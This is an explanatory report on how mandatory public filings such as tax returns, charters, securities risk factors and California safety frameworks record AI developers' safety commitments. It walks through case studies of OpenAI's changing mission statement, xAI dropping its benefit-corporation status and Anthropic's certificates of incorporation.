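# Mandatory public filings as a record of AI developers' safety commitments

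## What compelled filings are and how a change in one is read

AI developers must file certain documents with public authorities or publish them. A US nonprofit files a tax return each year. A corporation files founding papers with the state where it incorporates, and a company that sells shares to the public files a prospectus and then annual reports. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a plan for limiting severe risks from their most capable models, and the European Union's AI Act also requires documentation. Legislators wrote most of these rules with tax, fraud and company law in mind, but several of the documents contain sentences about safety. Because the documents are dated and old copies survive, an outsider can compare two versions to see what a developer has stopped promising.

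A compelled filing is a document that the law requires an organisation to submit to an authority or to publish. A voluntary pledge is a public promise that no law required the company to make. For years the most detailed pledges were safety frameworks, which are developers' published plans for finding and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published its Preparedness Framework that December. An unannounced weakening occurs when a company loosens or narrows an obligation stated in a filing or pledge without announcing or explaining the change.

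California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, turned safety frameworks from voluntary documents into a legal requirement. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects the frameworks of twelve developers and traces how seven of them revised theirs. It lists two documents for Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework, and one clause of the latter follows the California statute almost word for word. A reader has to establish which document the law covers before weighing a change in either.

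### What the law does and does not compel

A law can require a document, and punish lies in it, without requiring any promise about safety. The clearest example is Form 990, the yearly return that most US tax-exempt organisations file with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and that the public may read. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 990 Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) tell the filer to state its mission, or to enter "None" if its governing body has not adopted one. A nonprofit can therefore remove safety from its mission and still meet this requirement by reporting the new wording accurately.

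The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates what companies tell investors. The SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019) explains that staff review filings selectively and look for missing or unclear disclosure. They do not judge the merits of any transaction, and their review does not guarantee that a filing is accurate. If an AI company warned investors that its product might contribute to a catastrophe, the staff would ask whether the warning was clear and complete, not whether the company should build the product.

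California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* goes further. It requires a large developer to publish a framework that "describes how" it approaches matters such as danger thresholds and outside testing, and then to comply with that framework. But the developer decides how high to set the thresholds.

### Description, duty, warning and plan

All this means that the word "safety" can sit in four quite different kinds of sentence, and deleting it has different consequences in each.

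The Form 990 tax return has space for an organisation's mission in two places, under different rules. In the summary on the first page, the filer may give its mission or its main activities, "whichever the organization wishes to highlight", so a word missing there may only mean that the filer chose different text. Part III requires the mission the organisation has actually adopted. If a word disappears from that part, either the mission statement has changed or the return is wrong. The best-known example is OpenAI's returns, from which the word "safely" eventually disappeared. The mission line creates no duty by itself, but it is dated evidence of how an organisation's leaders chose to describe it, in a return signed by an officer who can be prosecuted if the return is fraudulent.

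A charter (called a certificate of incorporation in Delaware and articles of incorporation in Nevada) is different because it imposes a legal duty. The charter of a public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company, names a public purpose that directors must weigh alongside profit. An amendment that removes the purpose also ends that duty, which is why it mattered that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave up this status in Nevada. Charter amendments are rare, and they leave little doubt about who agreed, since the board and usually the shareholders must approve them. The duty itself is the weak point, because directors may consider safety and still choose profit.

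A risk factor is a passage in a US securities filing that warns investors of something that could harm the company. Item 105 of the SEC's Regulation S-K requires companies to disclose the material factors that make an investment speculative or risky. National Law Review reprints the version that the SEC adopted in 2020, and FindLaw's *§ 17.229.105 (Item 105) Risk factors* also includes the requirement to use plain English. A new risk factor is not a commitment, and the risk it describes may not be new. Eth and Greer (2024) point out in *The risk in disclosing risk factors* that many companies print pages of these warnings because they believe that doing so reduces their exposure to investor lawsuits. A company that adds "our safeguards may fail" can point to that warning if a shareholder later complains that the risk was not disclosed.

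A change from "will" to "may" weakens a promise, but in a warning the change to look for is from "could" to "has", which suggests that the harm has already happened. Some warnings may also soon be deleted for reasons unrelated to any company's conduct. In February 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, and a senior official, James Moloney, criticised risk factors as too long and too defensive and suggested remedies such as a standard set of baseline risks, according to JD Supra's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities*. If the SEC adopts such a set, many annual reports could drop familiar warnings in the same year.

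California law requires a large developer to follow its own safety framework, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. The developer may change the framework if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change. An edit therefore changes what the state can punish. For example, skipping a test breaks the law while the framework requires it, but not after the developer removes that requirement.

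### The main filings and where to find them

The table below gives the practical details. Form 10-K is the annual report that companies listed in the United States file with the SEC. Form S-1 is the registration statement, including the prospectus, that a company files before it sells shares to the US public. The Form 990 terms come from the IRS, the California terms from the two sections of the code, and the timing of European framework updates from Zhu. The other entries follow from general company, securities and EU law.

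| Filing | Who must file | Text that bears on safety | How often | Who may read it | Usual delay | Penalty for a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form 990 | Most US tax-exempt organisations with receipts of $200,000 or assets of $500,000 | Mission and program descriptions (description) | Yearly | Anyone, apart from most donor details | 4½ months after the year ends, or 10½ with an extension, plus processing | Up to $65,000 for incorrect information from a large filer; fines and prison for fraud |
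| Charter | Every corporation, in its state of incorporation | Purpose clause and any public benefit (duty) | At founding and at each amendment | Anyone, often for a fee | Days to weeks | In Delaware, the signer affirms the facts under penalty of perjury |
| Form 10-K | Companies listed in the United States | Risk factors (warning) | Yearly | Anyone, free | 60 to 90 days after the year ends | SEC penalties and investor lawsuits; prison for wilful falsehood |
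| Form S-1 | Companies about to sell shares to the US public | Risk factors; account of business and governance (warning) | Once per offering, plus amendments | Anyone, once public; early drafts can stay confidential | None after public filing | As for Form 10-K; buyers can also sue the company without proving intent |
| Framework under SB 53 | Developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million | The whole document (plan) | Yearly review; new text after a material change | Anyone, subject to redactions | Up to 30 days after a change | Up to $1 million per violation; only the Attorney General may sue |
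| Documentation under the EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose AI models, with more duties for the most capable | Safety framework and model documentation (plan) | Continuous; signatories of the EU's code of practice review the framework yearly | Mainly the EU's AI Office; the public sees part | Five business days for a framework update to reach the AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

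Most of the US material is in three public sources. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, runs Nonprofit Explorer, a free database of Form 990 returns. The SEC's database, EDGAR, has annual reports, prospectuses, and the letters in which SEC staff question a company about a filing, along with the company's replies. The staff wait at least 20 business days after a review ends to release this correspondence, under a policy that the SEC (2011) announced for reviews from 2012 onward. Charters are held by state corporate registries, such as Delaware's Division of Corporations and the office of Nevada's Secretary of State, which often charge for copies.

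California's frameworks have no equivalent central repository. The statute requires each developer to publish its framework on its own website, but the section that sets this duty doesn't require developers to keep superseded versions online. If a developer removes last year's text, readers need a copy they saved themselves or one from the Internet Archive, which may not have captured it.

Even EDGAR holds only what the rules require at the time. The Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency* reports that on 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to end the rule under which companies publish shareholders' proposals, and to drop the separate annual report to shareholders. Companies would still file Form 10-K, but researchers would lose the record of what investors had asked a company to do, which is sometimes the only sign that anyone connected to the company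 was worried.

### Comparing two versions, step by step

Suppose an imaginary developer, Larch, writes in its 2026 safety framework, "Before releasing any model, we will have outside experts test it for severe risks, including biological and cyber risks." In its 2027 framework, Larch writes, "Before releasing a major model, we may have experts test it for severe risks, such as biological risks."

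The work starts with collecting every version, including those that share a version number. A nonprofit can amend an old return at any time, and a company usually amends its prospectus several times before the sale. Developers also replace files without changing the version number. In March 2025 Meta replaced version 1.1 of its framework with another version 1.1, and Zhu found that the new text no longer covered models that merely match the most capable existing ones. Such changes can be detected by saving each file with its date and a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if even a comma is altered.

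The next step is to match each commitment in the old version with its counterpart in the new one, by subject rather than section number. If Larch had moved its sentence from page 4 to page 19, a word-processor comparison would show a deletion and an insertion rather than a move. The reader then looks through the new version for commitments that have no counterpart in the old one. Without this step, the reader would see only losses and miss any commitments the revision added.

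The reader then marks deletions, additions, changed verbs and changed scope. Zhu's codebook, a useful guide to which edits matter, treats a change as material if it alters any of six things: the scope of a commitment, the threshold or trigger, the actor, the strength of the obligation, what the company will disclose, or the consequence of a result. The strongest obligations use "must", "will", "commit to" or plain statements of present practice ("we test"). Next come "intend to", "aim to" and "expect to", then "may", "could" and "consider", and last "recommend" and "encourage".

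Every part of Larch's sentence is now weaker except the timing, which is still before release. "Any model" has become "a major model", and Larch will decide what counts as major. "Will" has become "may", which is two levels weaker. The word "outside" is gone, so Larch's own staff would qualify as the experts. Cyber risk is no longer mentioned. The least conspicuous edit is from "including" to "such as". Zhu follows a convention of legal drafting and reads a list after "including" as a guarantee that covers each named item, and a list after "such as" or "for example" as only an illustration. On that reading, biological testing is no longer guaranteed, even though the sentence still names it.

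Zhu counts commitments, so this change is one weakening. A researcher who split the sentence by topic would report more, perhaps five. Zhu also scores a commitment that loosens in one respect and tightens in another as weakened, with a flag, which somewhat raises the count of weakenings. Neither choice is wrong, but the count means little unless the reader knows how the researcher divided the text.

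After marking the changes, the reader looks for a stated reason. It may be in a changelog (the list of changes a company publishes with a new version), a blog post, or a redline (a copy with every edit marked). For a Form 990, the reader checks Schedule O, the free-text supplement where the IRS has filers describe significant changes to their programs and any amendments to an earlier return. For a prospectus, the SEC's letters may show that a passage changed because the staff objected to it.

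Suppose Larch's changelog has the line "Updated our approach to expert testing". A reader would know where to look, but not whether the promise became stronger or weaker. Zhu classes such cases as partially announced. Microsoft provides a real example. It used to promise to discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months, and in 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve. In its changelog, Microsoft described this as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". California and the EU's code of practice both set a yearly minimum, so Microsoft appears to have relaxed its schedule to the legal minimum and cited the law as the reason.

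Judgements about whether a company announced a change are the least reliable part of the method. Zhu had a language model code all 710 commitments from scratch three times, and the runs agreed closely on whether a change was material, with a Krippendorff's alpha (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.92 to 0.94. Two other models then coded a sample, but they agreed with Zhu's codes on whether the company had announced a change at only about 0.6, below the 0.667 that researchers commonly treat as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. No second human coded the changes independently. Most of the disagreements were between "announced" and "partially announced", so a claim that a company said nothing about a change is safer than a claim that it said too little. Neither claim establishes a motive, since people who write changelogs may simply list the changes they were proud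 of.

A duty missing from the framework may have moved to another document. Larch might have a new security policy with the sentence "We will have outside experts test every model for cyber risks". It would then be unfair to say that Larch had deleted its cyber commitment. But if the framework is the document that California can enforce and the security policy is a voluntary pledge, Larch still makes the commitment publicly, but the Attorney General can no longer enforce it.

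Last, the reader compares the filing with what the developer does. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises its risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part. If Larch's next report names an outside laboratory that tested for both biological and cyber risks, Larch is still doing testing it no longer promises, and it is now free to stop without editing its filing. Comparing texts will not catch the opposite case, in which a developer leaves a strong commitment unchanged but stops running the tests.

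## OpenAI's mission statement in its tax returns, 2016 to 2024

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory and kept the nonprofit when it set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation in October 2025, has filed a Form 990 for every year since 2016. In its 2023 return, it gave its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity". In the 2024 return, it cut "safely" and nearly everything else from the statement. The full set of returns supports a narrower conclusion than that of some commentators, who took the change as a sign that OpenAI now puts profit before safety. This is partly because the word was added much later than *Fortune* magazine reported.

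### What the form asks, and who answers for it

Form 990 has two mission fields, one on the first page and one in Part III. The two do not have to match, but they do in OpenAI's returns for 2020, 2023 and 2024.

The form has no question about whether the mission has changed since the previous year. Adler & Colvin's *New Years Resolutions Reporting Organizational Changes to the IRS* (2013) points to two other questions that seem as if they would reveal a change. The one in Part III is about significant changes in how the organisation runs its programs, and the one in Part VI is about significant changes to its governing documents. The IRS's *Exempt organization annual reporting requirements* lists a new mission or exempt purpose among the changes that a filer must summarise in Schedule O.

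But the governing documents are the articles, bylaws and similar documents. *Info on IRS compliance when amending governing documents* quotes an older version of the IRS instructions, which tells filers to leave out policies that a board adopted by resolution without amending those documents. So it seems a board that rewrites its mission statement by resolution can truthfully answer "No". In its 2018 return, OpenAI dropped a sentence about openness from its mission and answered "No".

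An officer signs the return under penalties of perjury, declaring it true, correct and complete to the best of their knowledge and belief. Chris Clark, then chief operating officer, signed the returns for 2018 and 2020, and chief executive Sam Altman signed those for 2023 and 2024. Nonprofit Issues, a publication for charity managers, warns that the organisation and the signing officer remain responsible even when an accounting firm prepares the return. The threat of perjury matters more for the financial figures than for the mission statement, because it is hard to prove that an organisation's stated hopes were false.

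In Schedule O of its 2024 return, OpenAI said that an audit committee of independent directors only reviews and approves the form, and that every director then receives a copy before filing. So the directors received the one-sentence mission before it was filed, though they may not have given it much attention.

The returns appear well after the year they cover. OpenAI's officers signed the four mentioned above on 15 November 2019, 15 November 2021, 13 November 2024 and 17 November 2025, each within two days of the extended filing deadline. (The 2025 deadline moved to the 17th because the 15th was a Saturday.) If the board had changed OpenAI's mission in January 2023, the public might not have read about it in a return until November 2024.

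The year on the form can also mislead, because a return may include later information. The 2024 return uses the name the nonprofit adopted on 28 October 2025, so someone updated the descriptions shortly before Altman signed it. The new mission sentence may likewise describe OpenAI as it was in late 2025.

### The wording, year by year

ProPublica's *Openai Inc* page in Nonprofit Explorer lists all nine returns from 2016 to 2024. To make the edits quicker to see, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison copied out the mission from each return and had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, load the texts into git. Git records successive versions of a file and can mark the differences between any two. As Willison (2026) describes in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, he had the assistant give each version an artificial date to match its return, then published the result.

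| Return for | Openness | Safety | Financial return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 and 2017 | Wants to "openly share our plans and capabilities" | Wants to "help the world build safe AI technology" | "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
| 2018 and 2019 | Nothing | As before | As before |
| 2020 | Nothing | As before | As before |
| 2021 | Nothing | Aims to "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | As before |
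| 2022 and 2023 | Nothing | As in 2021, and the AI "safely benefits humanity" | As before |
| 2024 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

OpenAI used the mission statement from its 2016 tax return in other filings too. Siviq, a website that republishes IRS data, has the 2016 version, in which OpenAI's goal was to "advance digital intelligence" in whatever way was most likely to benefit humanity as a whole. ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* reported in October 2024 that OpenAI had already used those words when it applied for tax exemption in 2016. OpenAI (2017) repeated them, along with its wish to share its plans openly, in registration papers for California.

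Openness was the first promise OpenAI dropped from its mission statement. Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc* reproduces the 2018 return, which omits the last sentence of the earlier statement. Clark signed that return in November 2019, so OpenAI may have deleted the sentence that year, when it created its for-profit subsidiary, rather than in 2018.

In 2020 OpenAI made a slight edit, shortening "humanity as a whole" to "humanity". The 2021 edit was larger and arguably strengthened the text on safety. OpenAI had previously wanted to help the world build safe AI, but it now described developing and deploying safe AI as its own goal, which makes OpenAI itself answerable for the result. Willison also noticed that the wording became more confident, changing from AI that was "most likely to benefit" humanity to AI that "benefits humanity". The only substantive change in 2022 was the added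 word "safely", and the 2023 text was identical. In its 2024 return, OpenAI replaced the whole statement with thirteen words: "OpenAIs mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity."

The word "safely" appeared in only two of the nine returns, those for 2022 and 2023. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, an article in *Fortune*, wrote that it appeared in every filing before 2024, but the year-by-year texts printed in the same article contradict this. The returns before 2022 all used the phrase "safe AI technology" instead. The 2024 mission is therefore the first without any form of the word "safe", which is more significant than the loss of "safely" alone. The headline's count is also wrong, because there have been six versions of the statement and therefore five changes.

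The returns show another retreat from openness outside the mission line, the only part that Willison and *Fortune* compared. Part VI includes a question about whether the public can see the organisation's governing documents, conflict-of-interest policy and financial statements. OpenAI answered "Documents available upon request" in its returns for 2016 and 2018, but "No documents available to the public except as required by law" in its return for 2024. This change is more concrete than the removal of a broad aspiration from the mission in 2018, because it concerns how OpenAI would respond to a journalist's request for the bylaws.

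### Whether the deletion was a retreat

Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who studies how nonprofits answer to the public, made the fullest case that the new wording signals that OpenAI now ranks profits above the safety of its products. He noticed that the word "safely" was missing while reading the 2024 return, and he set out his argument in the February 2026 article *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*. He noted that people were suing OpenAI over psychological manipulation and wrongful death, and that the wording changed as the business was converting into a more conventional for-profit company. Investors had put in $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt if OpenAI did not convert.

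Ebrahim's best argument is that it will be hard to hold either board accountable for safety if neither the Foundation's mission nor the company's mentions it, especially as all but one of the directors sit on both boards. The tax returns lend this some support. In the returns for 2023 and 2024, OpenAI wrote that each of its related organisations is "legally bound to pursue" the nonprofit's mission. If so, the mission's wording matters for the companies that build the models as well as for the nonprofit's tax filings.

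Another of Ebrahim's arguments is weaker. He concluded from the Foundation's 26% stake in the new company that its board had in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control. But he also reported that the Foundation appoints every member of the company's board. The stake determines how much of the profits the Foundation can expect, and affects who runs the business much less.

The main problem with Ebrahim's reading is that the sentence in the 2024 return was years old. In April 2018 OpenAI published a statement of principles called its Charter, which is separate from its certificate of incorporation. The Charter begins with almost the same sentence, which says OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is OpenAI's term for systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.)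 OpenAI's 2018 return lists the Charter among the year's achievements but gives the older mission on the first page. In the 2020 return, the mission field still refers to digital intelligence, but the account of the year's work describes the mission as "the development of Artificial General Intelligence that benefits humanity".

OpenAI thus described its mission differently to the public and to the IRS for about seven years, and the 2024 return may simply have made the two descriptions match. A lawyer updating the paperwork after the October 2025 restructuring would have had good reason to do that, since Part III is supposed to state the mission that the board adopted.

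This explains where the sentence came from, but not why OpenAI rewrote the tax-return version in 2021 and added "safely" in 2022, long after the shorter sentence was available. The extra word was unnecessary if "benefits humanity" already implied safety. If it was worth adding, its removal deserved an explanation, which the 2024 return doesn't give. OpenAI answered "Yes" when asked whether its governing documents had changed, but the only change it described in Schedule O was its new name.

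Gioino quotes the nearest thing to a reply, a passage OpenAI wrote when it announced its restructuring. OpenAI said it had "rephrased" its mission and planned to achieve it mainly by "attempting to build safe AGI" and sharing the benefits. "The words and approach changed to serve the same goal", it added. The passage predates Ebrahim's article and does not mention tax returns, and it probably refers to the 2018 rephrasing. But it shows that, by OpenAI's own account, the broad aim comes with a plan to build safe AGI, which OpenAI left out of the return.

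The rest of the 2024 return makes a deliberate purge of safety language unlikely. Words beginning with "safe" appear eleven times in the Part III paragraph on the year's work, compared with three in the 2023 return. OpenAI described a new Safety and Security Committee, research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend) and a safety partnership with Los Alamos National Laboratory. It also used the deleted phrase, "safely benefits humanity", to describe AI in one item on the same page as the new mission.

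The nonprofit also funded safety work in 2024. It gave away $7.6 million that year, of which at least $3.8 million went to universities and other groups for "superalignment", OpenAI's name for research on controlling AI systems far more capable than people. Another $1 million went to an AI safety fund. These sums are small compared with what OpenAI spends on building models, and they cover only 2024, not the Foundation's later plans. Still, if the organisation had wanted to erase safety from its return, it probably would not have listed these grants.

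The mission line also never contained OpenAI's most specific safety commitments. Those were in its Preparedness Framework and, after October 2025, in agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, which among other things let a safety committee halt a product's release. Ebrahim listed these conditions but objected that they are subordinate to a mission that no longer states their purpose.

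The removal of the clause about money may be more significant than the removal of "safely". "Unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" appeared in all eight returns from 2016 to 2023, much longer than "safely" did, and the Charter's opening sentence has nothing like it. The clause had also been hard to reconcile with OpenAI's financing for some time. By 2024 Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in exchange for a share of future profits, yet the 2023 return, which Altman signed in November 2024, still included the clause. Dropping it weakened the stated mission but made the return more accurate.

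On this evidence, OpenAI changed how it describes itself in 2024 without explaining why, and the edit removed a phrase that critics could have quoted against its directors. The edit is weak evidence that OpenAI decided to do less about safety.

### How carefully anyone writes these passages

Much of the argument above depends on how much thought goes into each word. The returns offer some evidence on this, because whole sentences are repeated from one year to the next. The 2023 and 2024 accounts of the year's work both begin with the same basic income study and end with OpenAI moving towards "safe, effective, and productive" AI that benefits all humanity.

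Some changes in the 2024 text look as if somebody replaced "OpenAI" with "OpenAI Foundation" throughout the document and did not read the result closely. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that the nonprofit "remains the governing body for all of OpenAI". In 2024 this became "the governing body for all of OpenAI Foundation", which makes the Foundation its own governing body. The OpenAI Scholars, a training program for researchers, became the "OpenAI Foundation Scholars". The mission line has also lacked an apostrophe ("OpenAIs") since 2016, but the other passages have the same error, which may come from the filing software.

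This is a reason for caution about small edits, such as the loss of "as a whole" in 2020. It also means that "safely benefits humanity" may have survived in the 2024 text through inattention, so its survival is weak evidence that OpenAI still stood by the phrase. The change of mission itself does not appear accidental, since no search-and-replace could turn the old paragraph into the new sentence.

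Academic work on the reliability of Form 990 has focused more on the figures than on the prose. *Expense Misreporting in Nonprofit Organizations* (Krishnan, Yetman and Yetman, 2006) found that at least some charities that reported no fundraising costs had misreported them. Charities have a motive to do this because donors dislike overheads. A mission statement has no correct value to check against, so the closest equivalent is to compare it with what the organisation tells other audiences. The mission statements in OpenAI's returns from 2018 to 2023 did not match its statements elsewhere.

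People rely on the text, even if it was loosely drafted. The IRS warns filers that the form is some people's main or only source of information about an organisation. Charity Navigator, which rates charities for donors, presents the sentence from the 2024 return as OpenAI's mission on its page *Openai Inc*, without indicating that the statement was ever longer.

### What a return covers now

The OpenAI Foundation is still a nonprofit and still has to file returns, so Gioino's description of the 2024 return as the last in which OpenAI claimed tax-exempt status is true only of the old arrangement. The Foundation's return for 2025, the first to cover the year of the restructuring, was due on 16 November 2026 with the usual extension. The law requires the Foundation to let the public inspect its returns, so readers need not wait for a copy to reach ProPublica.

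But the returns cover less and less of what people mean by "OpenAI". The IRS does not let a nonprofit add a separate organisation's figures to its own return, with a few exceptions such as joint ventures and certain wholly owned entities. When OpenAI set up its for-profit arm, the nonprofit's expenses fell from $51.5 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to ProPublica. The nonprofit had 113 employees in 2018 and one in 2024. Its total income in 2024 was $691,271, nearly all of it from investments, when the group as a whole was worth many billions.

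OpenAI's nonprofit has so far used its tax returns to describe the work of its for-profit entities. In the 2024 return, it reported the Sora video model and the o1-mini reasoning model as milestones that it achieved "through its control" of those entities. The Foundation could keep reporting such milestones because it appoints the company's directors, but it doesn't have to tell the IRS which models the company released or what tests it ran on them first. The company, OpenAI Group, pays tax like any other business, and its tax returns are confidential.

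The mission line is therefore only one of several parts of the 2025 return to compare with the previous year's. Because the restructuring involved new legal documents, Schedule O should summarize any significant changes to the Foundation's articles or bylaws, including its purposes, and a note about the new name would not be enough this time. The balance sheet should show how the Foundation records a stake that OpenAI values at about $130 billion, when the Foundation reported total assets of $14.7 million the year before. The safety committee belongs to the Foundation's board, not to the company, so Part III, which covers the Foundation's activities for the year, is a natural place to describe the committee's work, although the form does not require the Foundation to disclose whether the committee ever stopped a release.

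## Incorporation papers: xAI in Nevada, Anthropic and OpenAI in Delaware

The OpenAI Foundation's tax returns contain little about the company that now builds the models. There is more in the charter that the company had to file with Delaware to incorporate. xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI have all at some point been public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. That duty is much weaker than the name suggests, and xAI had been free of it for more than fifteen months before the public found out.

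### What the law requires

Elon Musk set up xAI in Nevada, which calls this type of company a benefit corporation and sets out the rules in the Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 78B*. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* contains Delaware's rules. The two states' rules differ on almost every point that matters to an outsider.

| | Nevada | Delaware |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose in the charter | A general benefit to society and the environment; a specific benefit is optional | At least one specific benefit |
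| Directors' duty | Consider a list of interests, including society and the environment | Balance stockholders' financial interests, the people affected and the named benefit |
| Report | Yearly, to shareholders and on the company's website | At least every two years, to stockholders only |
| Who may sue | The company, a director, a holder of 2% of a class of shares, a holder of 5% of the parent company, or anyone the articles or bylaws name | Stockholders who together own 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth if the company is listed and that is less |
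| Vote to end the status | Two-thirds of every class, including classes that normally have no vote | The ordinary vote for amending a charter, unless the company's own charter sets a higher one |

Delaware companies once needed the votes of two-thirds of their stock to drop public benefit corporation status. That rule was in a section of the code on the votes required for certain amendments, which Justia's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) lists. The legislature removed the rule in 2020, but Nevada kept its own two-thirds rule. Nevada's benefit corporation chapter lets shareholders who object when a company becomes a benefit corporation make it buy back their shares at market value, but gives no matching right to those who object when a company stops being one.

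Delaware's balancing duty is formally compulsory, since the statute says directors "shall" manage the company that way. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's page about its governance, says the law "expressly permits" balancing. "Permits" is weaker than "shall", but it is close to how the duty would probably work in court. Directors satisfy the duty if their decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". If a board heard its safety team argue against releasing a model, discussed the objections, and released the model anyway because a competitor was about to launch, a court would probably find that the board had done its duty.

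Nevada's reporting rule is more useful to outsiders than Delaware's. Each year the board must state whether, in its opinion, the company failed in any material respect to pursue its public purpose, and if so, how. The company must use a standard that an independent body developed, but it assesses itself and needs no outside audit. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* incorrectly states that an outsider would assess xAI every year.

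### How xAI lost its status

Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation. The Decoder quoted the company's purpose as making a "material positive impact on society and the environment". Those words come from Nevada's definition of a general public benefit, which every benefit corporation in the state must pursue. They aren't specific to AI and don't mention safety.

By 9 May 2024 xAI was no longer a benefit corporation. To end that status under Nevada law, xAI had to get the approval of two-thirds of every class of shares and delete from its articles the statement that it was a benefit corporation. If xAI followed that procedure, its main investors knew of the change, but neither they nor the company had a duty to tell anyone else.

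Nearly a year later, outsiders were still describing xAI as a public benefit corporation. On 5 May 2025, Fortune (2025) named it alongside Anthropic as an AI company that had chosen that legal form. The same month, court papers in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI also gave xAI's old status. Musk was suing partly over OpenAI's departure from its founding mission, so OpenAI's lawyers had good reason to check his own company's legal form.

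Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit legal group that follows AI companies, discovered the change, and CNBC reported it on 25 August 2025, 473 days (about fifteen and a half months) after 9 May 2024. The gap is a little longer if xAI filed the amendment before 9 May 2024, and a little shorter if measured to the day LASST found the change.

The missing benefit reports might have raised suspicion sooner, since xAI appears never to have published one. Nevada gives a benefit corporation 120 days after its financial year ends to send the report to shareholders, and requires it to post all its reports online. If xAI's year ended in December, its first report was due on 29 April 2024, ten days before the date by which it had lost benefit corporation status. So xAI probably owed at most one report, and may have owed none if it dropped the status in April. Anyone who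 looked for the report that summer and found nothing could not have told whether xAI was breaking the law or was no longer subject to it.

The amendment had a modest legal effect. It removed xAI's duties to consider the wider effects of its decisions and to report, but directors of an ordinary Nevada corporation are still free to consider those effects. xAI weakened its obligations without announcing it, but the change is poor evidence of how xAI tested its models or what risks it accepted, because the deleted text had never covered those subjects. It is better evidence of how little attention anyone paid to the status while xAI had it. A state charter amendment does not come with a press release, and an outsider usually finds it only by looking up the company and ordering the documents. xAI later became part of SpaceX, whose own filings contain far more about its safety record.

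### Anthropic's certificates

Anthropic has been a Delaware public benefit corporation since it began in 2021. In June 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, which tracks what AI developers do about safety, obtained Anthropic's certificate of incorporation and its earlier versions from the state and put copies in a public Google Drive folder. Willison (2026), who had compared the mission statements in OpenAI's tax returns, compared those in Anthropic's certificates in a short note.

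He found one change, in the wording of Anthropic's public benefit. In the 2021 certificate, the benefit is to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Every later certificate up to 2024 replaces that ending with "for the long term benefit of humanity". The verbs and the word "responsibly" stayed the same, and neither version contains the word "safe".

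The new wording arguably suits a company worried about catastrophe slightly better. A director who wanted to delay a useful product because of a remote but terrible risk could point to "long term", whereas "technological improvement" might favour releasing it. But under both versions, directors must balance the purpose against profit and the interests of people the company affects. Courts would defer to them just as much, and nobody gains a right to sue. By Zhu's test, the edit changes the commitment's scope but not its strength.

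The purpose is also so broad that it would rarely conflict with a commercial decision. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's founders believe the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. A board that holds this view can describe almost any profitable release as a step towards the long-term benefit of humanity, and may well believe this.

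The summary of ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) describes a commitment, made at the company's founding, to "prioritize humanity's benefit". But neither version of Anthropic's purpose clause ranks humanity's benefit above profit, and Delaware law by itself requires only balance. The headline adds that Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing gives it "wiggle room", but the company had much of that room from the start.

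Stein-Perlman was more interested in the part of the certificate about Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a special class of stock and can elect some of the company's directors. Anthropic had said publicly that "sufficiently large supermajorities" of stockholders could change the Trust's powers without its consent, but had not said how large they had to be. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* gives the figures.

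Until November 2025, stockholders could change the Trust provisions with 75% of the voting power, excluding the Trust's own shares. They could also do so with a simple majority of each of three groups: the founders' voting common stock, the earliest series of preferred stock, and the other voting preferred stock. After that date, the first route required 85%, and the second required 75% of the founders' stock, 75% of the other preferred stock, and half of the earliest series. Both routes also required the agreement of three-quarters of the board, which protected the Trust once it could elect three of the five directors.

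Stein-Perlman listed no comparable hurdle for amending the purpose clause, so Anthropic may have found it easier to change the sentence about humanity than the rules about who elects its board. If so, the arrangement is sensible, because who does the balancing matters more to the outcome than how the charter words the purpose.

These figures were available from Delaware all along, but the certificate containing them is long and dense, and Stein-Perlman advised his readers not to read it. The certificate did not resolve his main worry. The company and some stockholders could "enforce" the Trust under a separate contract, the Trust Agreement, which was not public at the time, so he could not tell whether that power was a formality or a way around the Trust.

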